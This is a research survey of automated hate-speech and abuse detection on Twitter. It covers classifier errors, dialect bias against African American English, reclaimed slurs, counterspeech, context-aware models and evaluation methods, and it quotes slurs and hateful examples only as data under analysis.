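The classifier also used character sequences from users' profile descriptions, so it did not rely purely on tweets. These sequences could have made it easier to recognise the few users who had written all the racist tweets.

A fine-tuned transformer such as BERT turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, then repeatedly adjusts each list according to the other words in the tweet. "Bitch" therefore gets different numbers after "he called me a" than after "you stupid". The network combines these lists into one, *h*, and its last layer computes

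*P*(class *c*) = exp(*w*_c · *h* + *b*_c) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all classes.

Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network to reproduce the labels. The network can use the rest of the sentence, but it is less likely to learn to if it can predict the labels without it. If nearly every training tweet with "bitch" has the label "offensive", the network can usually predict that label from the word alone.

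A prompted language model can classify tweets without labelled examples. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma, for example, receives a written policy along with the text. Its score is the probability that it would answer "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the text breaks the policy, as Chance and Chang explain in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026). Other models write a label and sometimes a reason.

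### Errors in a three-class classifier

Davidson and colleagues trained three logistic regression classifiers, each separating one class from the other two, and assigned every tweet the class with the highest probability. The overall F1 was 0.90, but on hate speech precision was only 0.44 and recall 0.61. These weak results had little effect on the overall score because offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by about 15 to 1.

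The researchers concluded that the classifier tended to choose less hateful labels than the annotators. It missed almost 40% of the hate speech but labelled only 5% of offensive tweets as hateful. However, there were so many offensive tweets that the classifier wrongly applied the hate label about twice as often as it wrongly withheld it.

Davidson and colleagues then read the misclassified tweets. The table gives the main types.

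| Annotators' label | Classifier's label | Example | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Offensive | A tweet asking why nobody boycotts the "racist" Redskins | Annotators reacted to the team's name, a slur |
| Hate speech | Offensive | An antisemitic insult ending "Heil Hitler!" | It lacked the terms most strongly linked to hate |
| Hate speech | Wrong class | A call to bulldoze Chinatown | Anti-Chinese hate was rare in the data |
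| Offensive | Hate speech | Everyday talk or rap lyrics with several slurs | The weights of the slurs added up |
| Not hate speech | Hate speech | A tweet about white people needing guns against "subhuman trash" | Annotators missed the hate |

In the first and last rows, the classifier was probably right and the annotators wrong, but both rows count as classifier errors. Annotators also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. The classifier learned the same distinction, so matching the labels more closely would not have made it better at detecting hatred of women.

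### When words are good evidence

Words are often a good guide to abuse. The tweets that Davidson and colleagues' classifier scored as most hateful tended to contain several racist or homophobic slurs, and the paper's examples are plainly hateful. A slur's spelling was informative too, because the n-word ending in "-er" generally appeared in hate speech, while the form ending in "-a" was also common in everyday talk. On a representative day of tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of text-only scores, so these scores can help decide what a person should review first.

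Sometimes the tweet is also the only text available. An opening tweet has no parent, and an old reply's parent may have been deleted. A text-only detector can score both without any change to its method. But a high score doesn't distinguish a slur used as an attack from the harmless uses described below.

### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many African Americans use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined whether detectors mistake it for abuse. They estimated the probability that each tweet was in AAE, using a program trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson and colleagues' data, and 0.35 with "abusive" in Founta and colleagues' data.

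Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors on AAE with its errors on "white-aligned" English, the program's category for tweets that resemble those from mostly white areas.

| Training data | Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Inoffensive tweet called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive or hateful tweet called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
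| Founta and colleagues | Non-abusive tweet called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive, hateful or spam tweet called normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The detectors were too strict with AAE and too lenient with white-aligned English. Overall accuracy does not show this. On Davidson and colleagues' data, it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), because almost all the AAE tweets were labelled "offensive". If the network misclassified 46.3% of the AAE tweets without that label, and errors made up only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, then at most 12% of AAE tweets lacked the label. The network had seen very little inoffensive AAE, partly because the researchers had collected tweets by searching for slurs.

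The same networks gave AAE tweets about twice the average probability of being offensive or abusive in a separate collection of 56 million tweets. This is evidence of bias only if AAE tweets are not more offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues assume. The dialect program identifies AAE by its vocabulary, including words such as "ass", so it will tend to pick out tweets that any profanity detector would flag. A comparison based on users' self-reported race avoids this problem, and it showed a smaller but still substantial gap, with an average probability of "offensive" of 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* found higher rates of predicted abuse for AAE with all five of the Twitter datasets it tested.

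To find out whether annotators contributed to the bias, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers with the tweet alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race prompt. Only the race prompt significantly changed how often workers said that the tweet offended them personally, lowering the share from 26.9% to 18.0%.

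The experiment shows that workers judge the same words differently when they think about who wrote them. Sap and colleagues had no independent judgement of which tweets were offensive, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower figures are more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back from calling tweets offensive to avoid seeming prejudiced. Labels from people who use AAE would be a better test.

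Current language models also handle AAE differently from standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models were more likely to continue AAE text in standard English than in AAE, especially after constructions such as "ain't nobody". This doesn't show that the models would flag AAE as abuse, but it is a good reason to check whether they do.

### Reclaimed slurs

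A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it insults use among themselves, often with pride or affection. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues collected 300 posts, about half of them from Twitter, that contained the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") or "bitch". Twenty-one annotators from the groups these words insult said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, first if the post's author belonged to the group and then if they did not. The researchers compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for "identity attack". The table gives the average difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

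| Slur | If the author belongs to the group | If the author does not |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for the n-word suit its use by outsiders much better than its use by Black authors. It scored every post containing the word at 0.40 or higher, and gave a high score to a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname. It also made errors unrelated to reclamation, such as on a post that used the f-word as British slang for cigarettes.

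Chance and Chang tested eight generative models on the same posts by asking whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with the annotators' majority label, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, kappa was negative for nearly every model and no higher than 0.04 for any. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, and only two models did better, both only when the prompt included definitions. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers designed it for chatbot requests rather than tweets.

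Chance and Chang conclude that the models fail most on language reclaimed by Black communities, which may be true, but their labels cannot establish it. The annotators barely agreed about which uses were reclaimed, with an alpha of 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The models did worst on the n-word, whose labels were closest to random. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, but the basic prompt did not tell the models this. The models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

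Newer systems had similar difficulties in a competition early in 2026. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, which was to identify reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in social media posts, mostly tweets. The best macro-averaged F1 was 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English, where always answering "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48. The winning English system used the language model Claude 4.5 Haiku. Annotator agreement was also highest in Italian (alpha 0.60), followed by Spanish (0.30) and English (0.16).

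The systems could have scored high on Italian without recognizing reclamation, because some words almost always go with one label in the test set. All 32 posts containing "forcio", an altered spelling of an anti-gay slur, were labeled reclaimed, while 451 of the 456 containing "trans" were labeled not reclaimed. A rule that marks every post containing "trans" as not reclaimed would classify about 63% of the test set with five errors, but it would fail wherever trans people use the term with pride.

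Models also differ in how they treat a slur in a positive sentence. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation model treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Which treatment is right depends on the definition of abuse. For example, under Waseem and Hovy's first criterion, any racial or sexist slur makes a tweet offensive.

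Telling a model who wrote the post may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) told three models that the author belonged to the group, but their F1 was still no higher than 0.39 for detecting posts that were harmful even when a group member wrote them. Giving the models examples with explanations helped them recognise reclaimed uses of slurs. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) had 1,854 people and several models judge simulated posts that also showed who the author was. It found that the models could adjust their verdicts much as people did.

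### Quoted abuse and counterspeech

Philosophers distinguish between using a phrase and mentioning it. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase, while someone who writes that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it to reject it. Counterspeech, which challenges hate or misinformation, often has to repeat what it opposes.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on hateful statements, each paired with an expert-written reply. An ideal detector would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies.

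| Detector | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors of both kinds combined. To find out why it made them, Gligorić and colleagues separately asked it whether each text used or mentioned the harmful phrase. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. This suggests that confusing the two causes some of the false positives, although hard texts could also cause both errors without one leading to the other.

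GPT-4's false positives also varied by the group mentioned. It flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people, but 1.2% of those defending women and 0.8% of those defending migrants. Quotation marks should help a reader recognise a mention, but replies containing them had more false positives. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6% of replies with quotation marks as hate speech, compared with 7.2% of those without. The percentages imply that only about seven replies had quotation marks, so the hate speech result is weak, but the pattern was clearer for misinformation. Replies with quotation marks may have been flagged more often because the quoted wording was more severe.

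These replies were carefully written, but tweets often leave out quotation marks and explanations. When Tonneau and colleagues tested detectors on real tweets, the false positives still included tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech.

### Abuse without slurs

The table's last column shows the opposite failure. A detector that relies on swear words and slurs will miss statements like "Jews are born greedy", which contains no such words. Davidson and colleagues found the same problem in hateful tweets that their classifier labelled "neither".

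One remedy is to give the classifier the background knowledge needed to understand the tweet. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had a language model write background information for implicitly hateful tweets, then tested four ways of giving it to a classifier. This information could explain a coded term or a historical stereotype, but not what an earlier tweet said, so it would not help with the reply "A brick is more effective", whose violent meaning depends entirely on its parent tweet.

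### What debiasing can achieve

Debiasing is meant to stop a detector from treating a harmless feature as evidence of abuse. The simplest way is to change the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) explains that identity terms become false signals when they appear disproportionately in abusive examples. Wiegand and colleagues' remedy of adding mostly harmless tweets with the same words therefore applies here too. Researchers can then use sentence templates like Wang and Song's to test whether the scores still differ between groups.

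Another approach changes the training process. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess the tweet's dialect from the detector's internal numbers. The detector learns to predict abuse while making that guess fail. In its general form, it minimises

error in predicting abuse − λ × error in guessing dialect,

where λ sets how much hiding the dialect matters. This can work even if annotators were biased, but it depends on the dialect program. If that program associates a slur with AAE, training may remove information that the detector needs to recognise the slur as an attack. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also warns that detecting dialect from text is contested and can amount to guessing a person's race. That is a stronger objection to a platform that labels each user's dialect and sets different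 thresholds than to researchers who use estimates in an audit.

With a prompted model, a team can change the instructions instead. Gligorić and colleagues explained the difference between use and mention to GPT-4, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech it wrongly flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The replies were written by experts, so the improvement may not carry over to other replies.

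Instructions worked less reliably for reclaimed slurs. Definitions raised F1 for four of the models that Chance and Chang tested but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 on reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy allowed reclaimed language. The average violation probability it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift that did not help the model tell the two apart. The averages suggest a slight improvement, since the gap widened by 0.07, but lower scores for derogatory posts also mean that the model misses more real abuse.

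Studies of debiasing generally find some effect, but *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* notes that their results are hard to compare. Test labels can also be wrong, and if annotators mistakenly marked AAE tweets as offensive, a detector that stops making the same mistake will lose accuracy on those labels. To test whether debiasing worked, people who know the dialect or community should therefore relabel at least part of the test set, and researchers should report false positives and missed abuse separately for each group.

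## Detectors that also read the conversation, the author or the person attacked

A context-aware model is a detector that receives information beyond the target tweet's text. If it received the parent tweet along with "I'm fucking hanging up now", it could in principle recognise the joke. In most experiments, adding context has improved detectors a little or not at all, even though annotators change many labels once they see the conversation.

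### How context enters a model

The simplest method combines the parent tweet, a separator marker and the target tweet into one input. BERT adjusts the numbers that represent each word according to all the other words, so "my next call" in the parent can affect "hanging up" in the reply. BERT and similar networks accept only a limited number of words, so Bourgeade and colleagues had to shorten some contexts to fit the target tweet.

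Another method summarises each text with a separate network, then joins the two summaries. A long parent can no longer crowd out a short reply, but the model cannot link a word in one text to a word in the other, because it combines only their summaries. Bourgeade and colleagues tested a compromise based on a network called BART. One half processes the context, and the other processes the target tweet while drawing on the context's individual words.

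They also tested Context-Embed, which compresses the context into a single vector (a list of numbers) of the size normally used for one word. The program places this vector in front of the target tweet's words, as if it were an extra word. Writing *c* for the context, *t* for the target tweet and *E* for a network, the basic designs are

- joined: *h* = *E*(*c*, *t*)
- separate: *h* = [*E*₁(*c*), *E*₂(*t*)]
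- compressed: *h* = *E*₂(*E*₁(*c*), *t*₁, *t*₂, …)

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the target tweet's words, and *h* is the summary from which the last layer predicts the label. Compression saves space but must lose a lot of detail when the context is a long thread.

The program usually represents information about people as numbers, such as an account's age or follower count, and appends them to *h*. Some models also use numbers from other accounts connected to the author. A developer can also prompt a language model without training it, by pasting the thread into the prompt and saying which tweet to judge.

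### Why Menini's scores do not show that context does harm

Menini and colleagues trained BERT on both sets of labels for their 8,018 tweets. It reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.893 with the labels given to isolated tweets, when its input was only the target tweet. It reached 0.766 with the labels made in context, when its input also included the parent tweet. F1 on the abusive class fell from 0.826 to 0.572.

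The second set of labels had fewer abusive tweets, which could have made the task harder. Menini and colleagues therefore cut both sets to 800 abusive and 6,456 harmless tweets and trained BERT again. The scores were 0.903 and 0.772, so class balance does not explain the gap.

But the gap doesn't show that context harms a model either, because the labels changed along with the input. Measuring the effect of the input would require testing a text-only BERT on the labels made in context, and the paper's tables don't include that result. A score of 0.70 would have meant that context helped, and 0.80 that it did harm.

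The change of labels could easily cause a drop this large. If, as assumed earlier, about 18% of the tweets contain a listed profanity, the phi coefficients of 0.77 and 0.39 imply that a program flagging every such tweet would have an F1 on abuse of about 0.81 with the labels made without context and 0.45 with those made with it. This program never uses context, yet its score falls by more than BERT's did. Much of BERT's 0.893 probably came from treating swearing as abuse, as the annotators had done when they saw the tweets alone.

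Bourgeade and colleagues later ran the missing comparison on the 4,949 tweets they could still retrieve. On the labels made in context, a model that read only the tweet's text had a macro F1 of 77.0 (out of 100). The score was 76.0 with the parent tweet added, 77.0 with the opening tweet and 75.2 with both. These results suggest that context made little difference. The scores are not comparable with Menini and colleagues' because Bourgeade and colleagues started from a network already trained on toxic language.

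### Comparisons on the same labels

Four other studies tested models with and without context, using labels from annotators who had seen the context. The most recent, *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026), used 7,388 pairs of parent and reply in English and Danish, mostly from Twitter. The table shows results for models that joined the two texts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

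| Study | Texts | Measure | Target alone | With parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Wikipedia comments | AUC | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Bourgeade and colleagues | Menini's surviving tweets | Macro F1 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Dencker and colleagues, best model | Mostly tweets | F1 on hate speech | 65 | 67 |
| Yu and colleagues, best training | Reddit comments | Weighted F1 | 61 | 64 |
| *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* | Replies to news tweets | F1 on hate speech | 65.5 | 69.7 |

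Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tried separate networks for the two comments and found no consistent gain. When they pasted the parent comment in front of the target comment and sent both to Perspective, Perspective's AUC rose from 79.3 to 81.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each test used a fifth of the data, which included only about 30 toxic comments, so it could easily miss an improvement of a few points.

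Yu and colleagues report that context significantly improved their detector. However, their significance test compares the best context-aware model with a model that lacked both context and extra training data. The extra data alone raised the text-only model's score from 0.58 to 0.61. Adding context raised the score to 0.64, or about 20 more correct labels in a test set of about 710 comments. This gain is small but believable, since context helped by two or three points in all four training set-ups.

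They also examined errors that the context-aware model had corrected. In 48% of these, the target comment lacked the information needed to classify it. For example, one reply said that "they" can't but keep trying and make a mess, which readers can recognize as an insult to women only if they know that the parent comment asked "Women can hover?" Another 19% involved sarcasm or irony. The best model still made errors on negation and rhetorical questions. It also labelled "I have lost all respect for her" as hate, probably because the reply agreed with a hostile parent comment.

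*Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* provides the strongest evidence that context improves detection. The researchers labelled 56,869 Spanish replies to tweets by Argentine news outlets, 8,715 of them as hateful. They averaged results over ten training runs and tested on replies to articles absent from the training data. Adding the outlet's tweet raised both precision and recall, and F1 varied little between runs. F1 on the hateful class rose by 4.2 points, and macro F1 rose by 2.4 points, from 79.8 to 82.2. The abstract incorrectly reports the 4.2-point improvement as macro F1.

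When the model also had to identify which group a reply attacked, F1 rose by 17 points for hatred of criminals and by 12 for hatred of LGBTI people. One reply called something "great, an example to others" in response to a news tweet reporting that neighbours had beaten to death a man accused of stealing cars.

Some of this improvement may come from the topic. If replies to stories about transgender people are often hateful, a model can raise the score of every reply to such a story, regardless of its content. The researchers noticed that topic words in the headline gave their classifiers a hint. A detector that relied on this hint would have the familiar problem with words that often accompany abuse, but the words would be in the parent tweet.

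Dencker and colleagues' overall results are less encouraging than their best model's, because adding the parent lowered F1 on hate speech in the other three networks they tested, from 63 to 62, from 58 to 53 and from 55 to 37.

An early test on tweets, *Comparative Studies of Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter* (Lee, Yoon and Jung, 2018), had also found little overall effect from giving models the tweet that the target tweet answered or quoted. F1 on hateful tweets rose from 0.263 to 0.309 in one type of network and fell from 0.287 to 0.256 in another. The study scored models against Founta and colleagues' original labels, which describe tweets in isolation, so a model that used context correctly was penalised whenever the context changed a tweet's meaning.

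### Why context often adds so little

Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute their result to how few comments depend on context, since only 5.2% of their small sample changed label. But those changes included nine of the 16 comments that annotators called toxic in context. Some of the nine changes may have been accidental, but even if only half were real, a model that used context well should have found noticeably more toxicity.

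A shortage of training examples is a more plausible explanation. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained on about 90 toxic comments labelled in context, and Bourgeade and colleagues had roughly 280 abusive tweets from Menini's data. The researchers who studied replies to Argentine news had about 5,600 hateful replies for training and found the clearest improvement. But more examples do not guarantee an improvement. On a Reddit dataset with about 2,800 abusive training examples, Bourgeade and colleagues' macro F1 fell from 71.1 to 70.0 when they joined the parent to the target.

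Dencker and colleagues' models also predicted whether each reply agreed with its parent, a label that depends on the parent by definition. Their best model had an F1 of 0.71 for agreement without the parent as input and 0.72 with it. Wording such as "exactly" or "you're wrong" often signals agreement or disagreement, but the result still suggests that the model made little use of the parent even on a task where it was always relevant.

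Bourgeade and colleagues suspect that the additional words distract the model. In the Argentine data, F1 on hateful replies was 68.1 when the model received both the news tweet and the full article, which is worse than with the tweet alone but better than with no context. But Menini and colleagues found that the number of earlier tweets made no significant difference, and Bourgeade and colleagues found no correlation between text length and their models' predictions. Dencker and colleagues' pairs averaged only 84 tokens (words or pieces of words), so length is unlikely to explain their results.

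If distraction were the problem, processing the context separately should help. At least one of BART and Context-Embed beat joining the context to the text on four of Bourgeade and colleagues' five tasks, but both did worse on Menini's tweets. The largest improvement was in detecting hate speech in French tweets, where macro F1 rose from 54.8 without context to 77.9 when Context-Embed was given the parent tweet. But the text-only model had barely learned the task, with an F1 of 13 on the hateful class. The main results don't include BART or Context-Embed without context, so the models' design, rather than the context, may have produced much of the improvement.

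The model may also have received the wrong part of the thread. Bourgeade and colleagues noticed that hateful French tweets tended to respond to the parent tweet, whereas stereotypes often referred to the opening tweet. Their scores support this only weakly, since Context-Embed scored about the same on stereotypes with the opening tweet (64.5) as with the parent (64.6). They also cite a study of Facebook comments in which the opening post and comments that people had marked as relevant were useful, but the directly preceding comment was not. On Twitter, deleted tweets make it harder to supply the right context. Researchers could test whether the model received the wrong context by asking annotators which earlier tweet they relied on and giving the model only that one.

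### The author and the author's contacts

In *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018) classified users instead of tweets. They collected 100,386 users linked by retweets, with up to 200 recent tweets from each. Annotators read 4,972 of the profiles and judged 544 of the users hateful.

Hateful users were closely connected, with about 41% of their retweets going to other hateful users. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used GraphSage, a neural network that combines each user's features with those of neighbouring users in the retweet graph. The features described the words in a user's tweets, the user's activity and their position in the graph. GraphSage had an AUC of 95% and an F1 of 67.0, compared with 88% and 52.0 for a model that did not use information from neighbouring users.

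The way the researchers chose users may have exaggerated the improvement. They gave a starting score to everyone who had used words from a hate lexicon, spread the scores through the same retweet graph, and sampled users from four score ranges, so a user's position in the graph influenced whether they were labeled. But GraphSage was also better at distinguishing accounts that Twitter later suspended from randomly chosen active ones, with an AUC of 93% against 89%. The competing model was also fairly weak, since it averaged the words in all of a user's tweets and ignored word order.

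GraphSage's AUC was 95%, but the reported accuracy and F1 imply a precision of only about 56%, which means that annotators had labelled about four in every nine of the users it flagged as normal. Precision would be even lower on Twitter as a whole, where hateful users are presumably rarer than in this sample. A correct label for a user also doesn't apply to each of that user's tweets, many of which will be harmless.

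### The person attacked

In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) examined whether information about the person receiving a reply helps a model detect abuse. They used 153,144 replies to tweets by 2,367 accounts and gave their models various combinations of text, features of the reply and the tweet it answered, and details of the recipient's account, such as follower count.

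Account details alone gave an F1 of 0.17 to 0.34, depending on the model. Adding them to all the other features changed F1 by no more than two points. Models given the text of both tweets scored no higher than those given only the reply. Counts and sentiment scores from the two tweets were much more useful. One combination reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the same type of model given only the reply's text.

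Alharthi and colleagues conclude that context substantially improves detection. This is hard to accept because the labels came from Perspective, which scores text, and not from people who had read the exchange. The researchers checked some labels by hand and found reasonable agreement. But a model can do well here by predicting Perspective's score from the reply's words, and some of the most useful "contextual" features, such as the reply's negative sentiment, describe those words. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether information about the person attacked would help a model match human judgements made in context.

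The account details were also a poor substitute for what an annotator would want to know. Follower counts don't show whether two people are friends, whether the person attacked has asked the writer to stop, or whether a remark refers to that person's religion.

### Judging people by their contacts or their past

A detector that uses network features can flag one person because of another's behaviour. Someone may retweet hateful accounts to criticise them, or may share a dialect or an interest with many users whom the model classifies as hateful. If annotators have mistaken African American English for abuse, a retweet graph can spread that mistake to people who did not write the mislabelled tweets. The false positives will then concentrate in particular communities, and rewording a tweet will not help the people affected.

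A user's own past is fairer evidence, and X already considers earlier violations when it decides what to do about a new one. But a user's record is more relevant to the penalty than to the meaning of a tweet, because a harmless greeting is not abusive even if its author has broken the rules before.

A detector for repeated harassment needs the history between the sender and the person attacked, but it does not need to know whom the sender retweets.

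It seems reasonable to use network scores to decide which accounts a person reviews first, and to base the decision about a tweet on the tweet, its conversation and the writer's previous dealings with the person attacked. A team that includes network features in that decision should test the model on the same harmless tweets twice, first with the features of hateful users and then with those of ordinary users. Any difference in false positives is due to the writer's contacts.

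### Language models with background or a thread

Language models can supply background that the thread does not contain. Brook and Markov used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate explanations for their classifier, and the classifier's score depended on how the explanations were added to the input.

| Input to the classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.72 |
| Explanation appended to the tweet | 0.73 |
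| Tweet and explanation encoded separately | 0.75 |
| Explanation compressed, as in Context-Embed | 0.71 |
| Tweet rewritten to include the explanation | 0.71 |

Gemini scored 0.70 when Brook and Markov asked it to classify the tweets itself, so its knowledge was more useful as input to a trained classifier than for classifying tweets directly. The explanations also made the best classifier miss 158 hateful tweets that the text-only version had caught and flag 187 harmless ones that the text-only version had not flagged. One of the missed tweets called for killing all Christians. The explanations were on average more than four times as long as the tweets, and Brook and Markov suggest that they can make a short, explicit threat look like a description. One of the harmless tweets that the classifier flagged warned against joining the "groypers", a far-right movement whose hateful ideas the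 explanation had described.

A language model prompted with the whole thread does not have to learn from a few hundred abusive examples how to use context, as smaller networks did, and current models can process far more text than BERT. Such a model might therefore still benefit from context, despite the negative results above.

But a model that receives the parent post may still use it differently from people, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in Yue's experiment with news comments. Small trained networks remain competitive with some newer systems. Dencker and colleagues report that their networks substantially outperformed Jev, a 2026 model built for fast text classification, especially in Danish. That comparison does not include the strongest general models, which a team should test on its own tweets before choosing a detector.

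### A minimum fair test

A fair test changes only the context:

1. Annotators label every tweet with the conversation in view, and all models train and are scored on those labels.
2. The models have the same design and training tweets, with a fixed placeholder in place of the context for the text-only version. A prompted model gets the same instructions with and without the thread.
3. All tweets from one conversation go into either the training set or the test set.
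4. The researchers repeat the training several times and report how much the scores vary.
5. They report scores separately for context-sensitive tweets, meaning those whose human label changes when annotators see the conversation.

The last step matters because an average can hide a large improvement on context-sensitive tweets. Suppose 130 of 1,000 tweets are context-sensitive, about the share in Menini's data. If a text-only model correctly labels 40% of these and 92% of the rest, and a context-aware model correctly labels 60% and 90%, overall accuracy rises only from 85.2% to 86.1%.

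Researchers should also report separate scores for tweets that looked abusive when read alone and those that looked harmless. A model that merely becomes more lenient will improve on the first group and get worse on the second. Several people should relabel these tweets, since some labels change by chance.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses the conversation or only its topic by replacing each parent tweet with one from another conversation on the same subject. If the score stays the same, the model was not using the parent tweet's specific content.

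Menini and colleagues already have both sets of labels, including those for the 1,070 tweets whose label changed. Their BERT models trained for three passes through the data, each taking five to ten minutes, so the missing text-only model would take at most half an hour to train on each split.

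## Testing a detector on the tweets it will meet

Researchers usually test a detector on tweets held out from the dataset that trained it. Those tweets come from the same searches, authors and annotators as the training tweets, so the score estimates how the detector would do on more tweets collected and labeled the same way. Anyone who plans to use it on other tweets needs further tests.

### New authors

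In 2017 and 2018, two teams reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on Waseem and Hovy's data, far above the 74% Waseem and Hovy had reached. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete reran both teams' code and found that information about the test tweets had leaked into training. One team had learned its word vectors, the numbers that represent each word, from the whole labelled dataset. The other had duplicated examples of the rarer classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could appear in both the training and test sets. After Arango and colleagues corrected these mistakes, both scores fell below 80%.

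Two users had written 65% of the racist and sexist tweets that Arango and colleagues could retrieve. When the researchers tested the detectors only on tweets by users absent from the training data, macro-averaged F1 fell below 44%. A program that never flags anything would score about 40% on the whole dataset, if racism and sexism count as one class.

This test is very hard for this dataset because one user wrote more than 90% of the racist tweets. Putting that user in the test set leaves almost no racist tweets to train on, and putting them in the training set leaves almost none to test on. The low score therefore reflects a lack of variety in the training data as well as the detector's reliance on familiar authors. Arango and colleagues got better results on new tweets after adding some of Davidson and colleagues' data and capping the number of tweets per user.

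Separating authors between training and test data requires knowing who wrote each tweet, which many datasets leave out. The organisers of a 2019 competition on hate speech against immigrants and women declined to share this information with Arango and colleagues, citing privacy and arguing that detection should be about language, not users. An arbitrary number for each author would be enough to split the data, although it would also link each person's tweets together. The argument about language seems weak, since a detector meant to classify language should also work on tweets by people who are not in its training data.

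### Another dataset

Detectors trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets have done badly on almost all other data. According to Arango and colleagues, earlier researchers got an F1 below 10% on Wikipedia and the question site Formspring, and 15% on YouTube comments. The detector that had scored 93% scored only 33% and 47% on two other collections of tweets, so a change of platform cannot fully explain the poor results.

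Sampling bias explains part of such a drop, as Wiegand and colleagues' football test showed, and different definitions explain another part. Waseem and Hovy's annotators had no label for homophobia, for example, so a detector trained on their labels will look worse on a dataset that counts homophobic tweets as hate speech. A team can estimate how much the definitions matter by relabelling a few hundred tweets from the second dataset under the first dataset's guidelines. If the detector still scores low on those tweets, the cause is probably the tweets rather than the definitions.

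A good score on a second dataset is reassuring only if its creators found their tweets in a different way, because a detector trained on one boosted dataset can score well on another by relying on swear words alone.

### HateCheck's targeted cases

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short test cases to find which kinds of tweet a detector misclassifies, because a low score on another dataset does not reveal this. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, then drew up 29 tests containing 3,728 cases. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, and 11 cover harmless statements that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Five annotators judged every case, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.93.

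The researchers used the cases to test two BERT models, Perspective's "identity attack" score and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table gives the percentage of cases each one classified correctly.

| Cases | BERT, Davidson's data | BERT, Founta's data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
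| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
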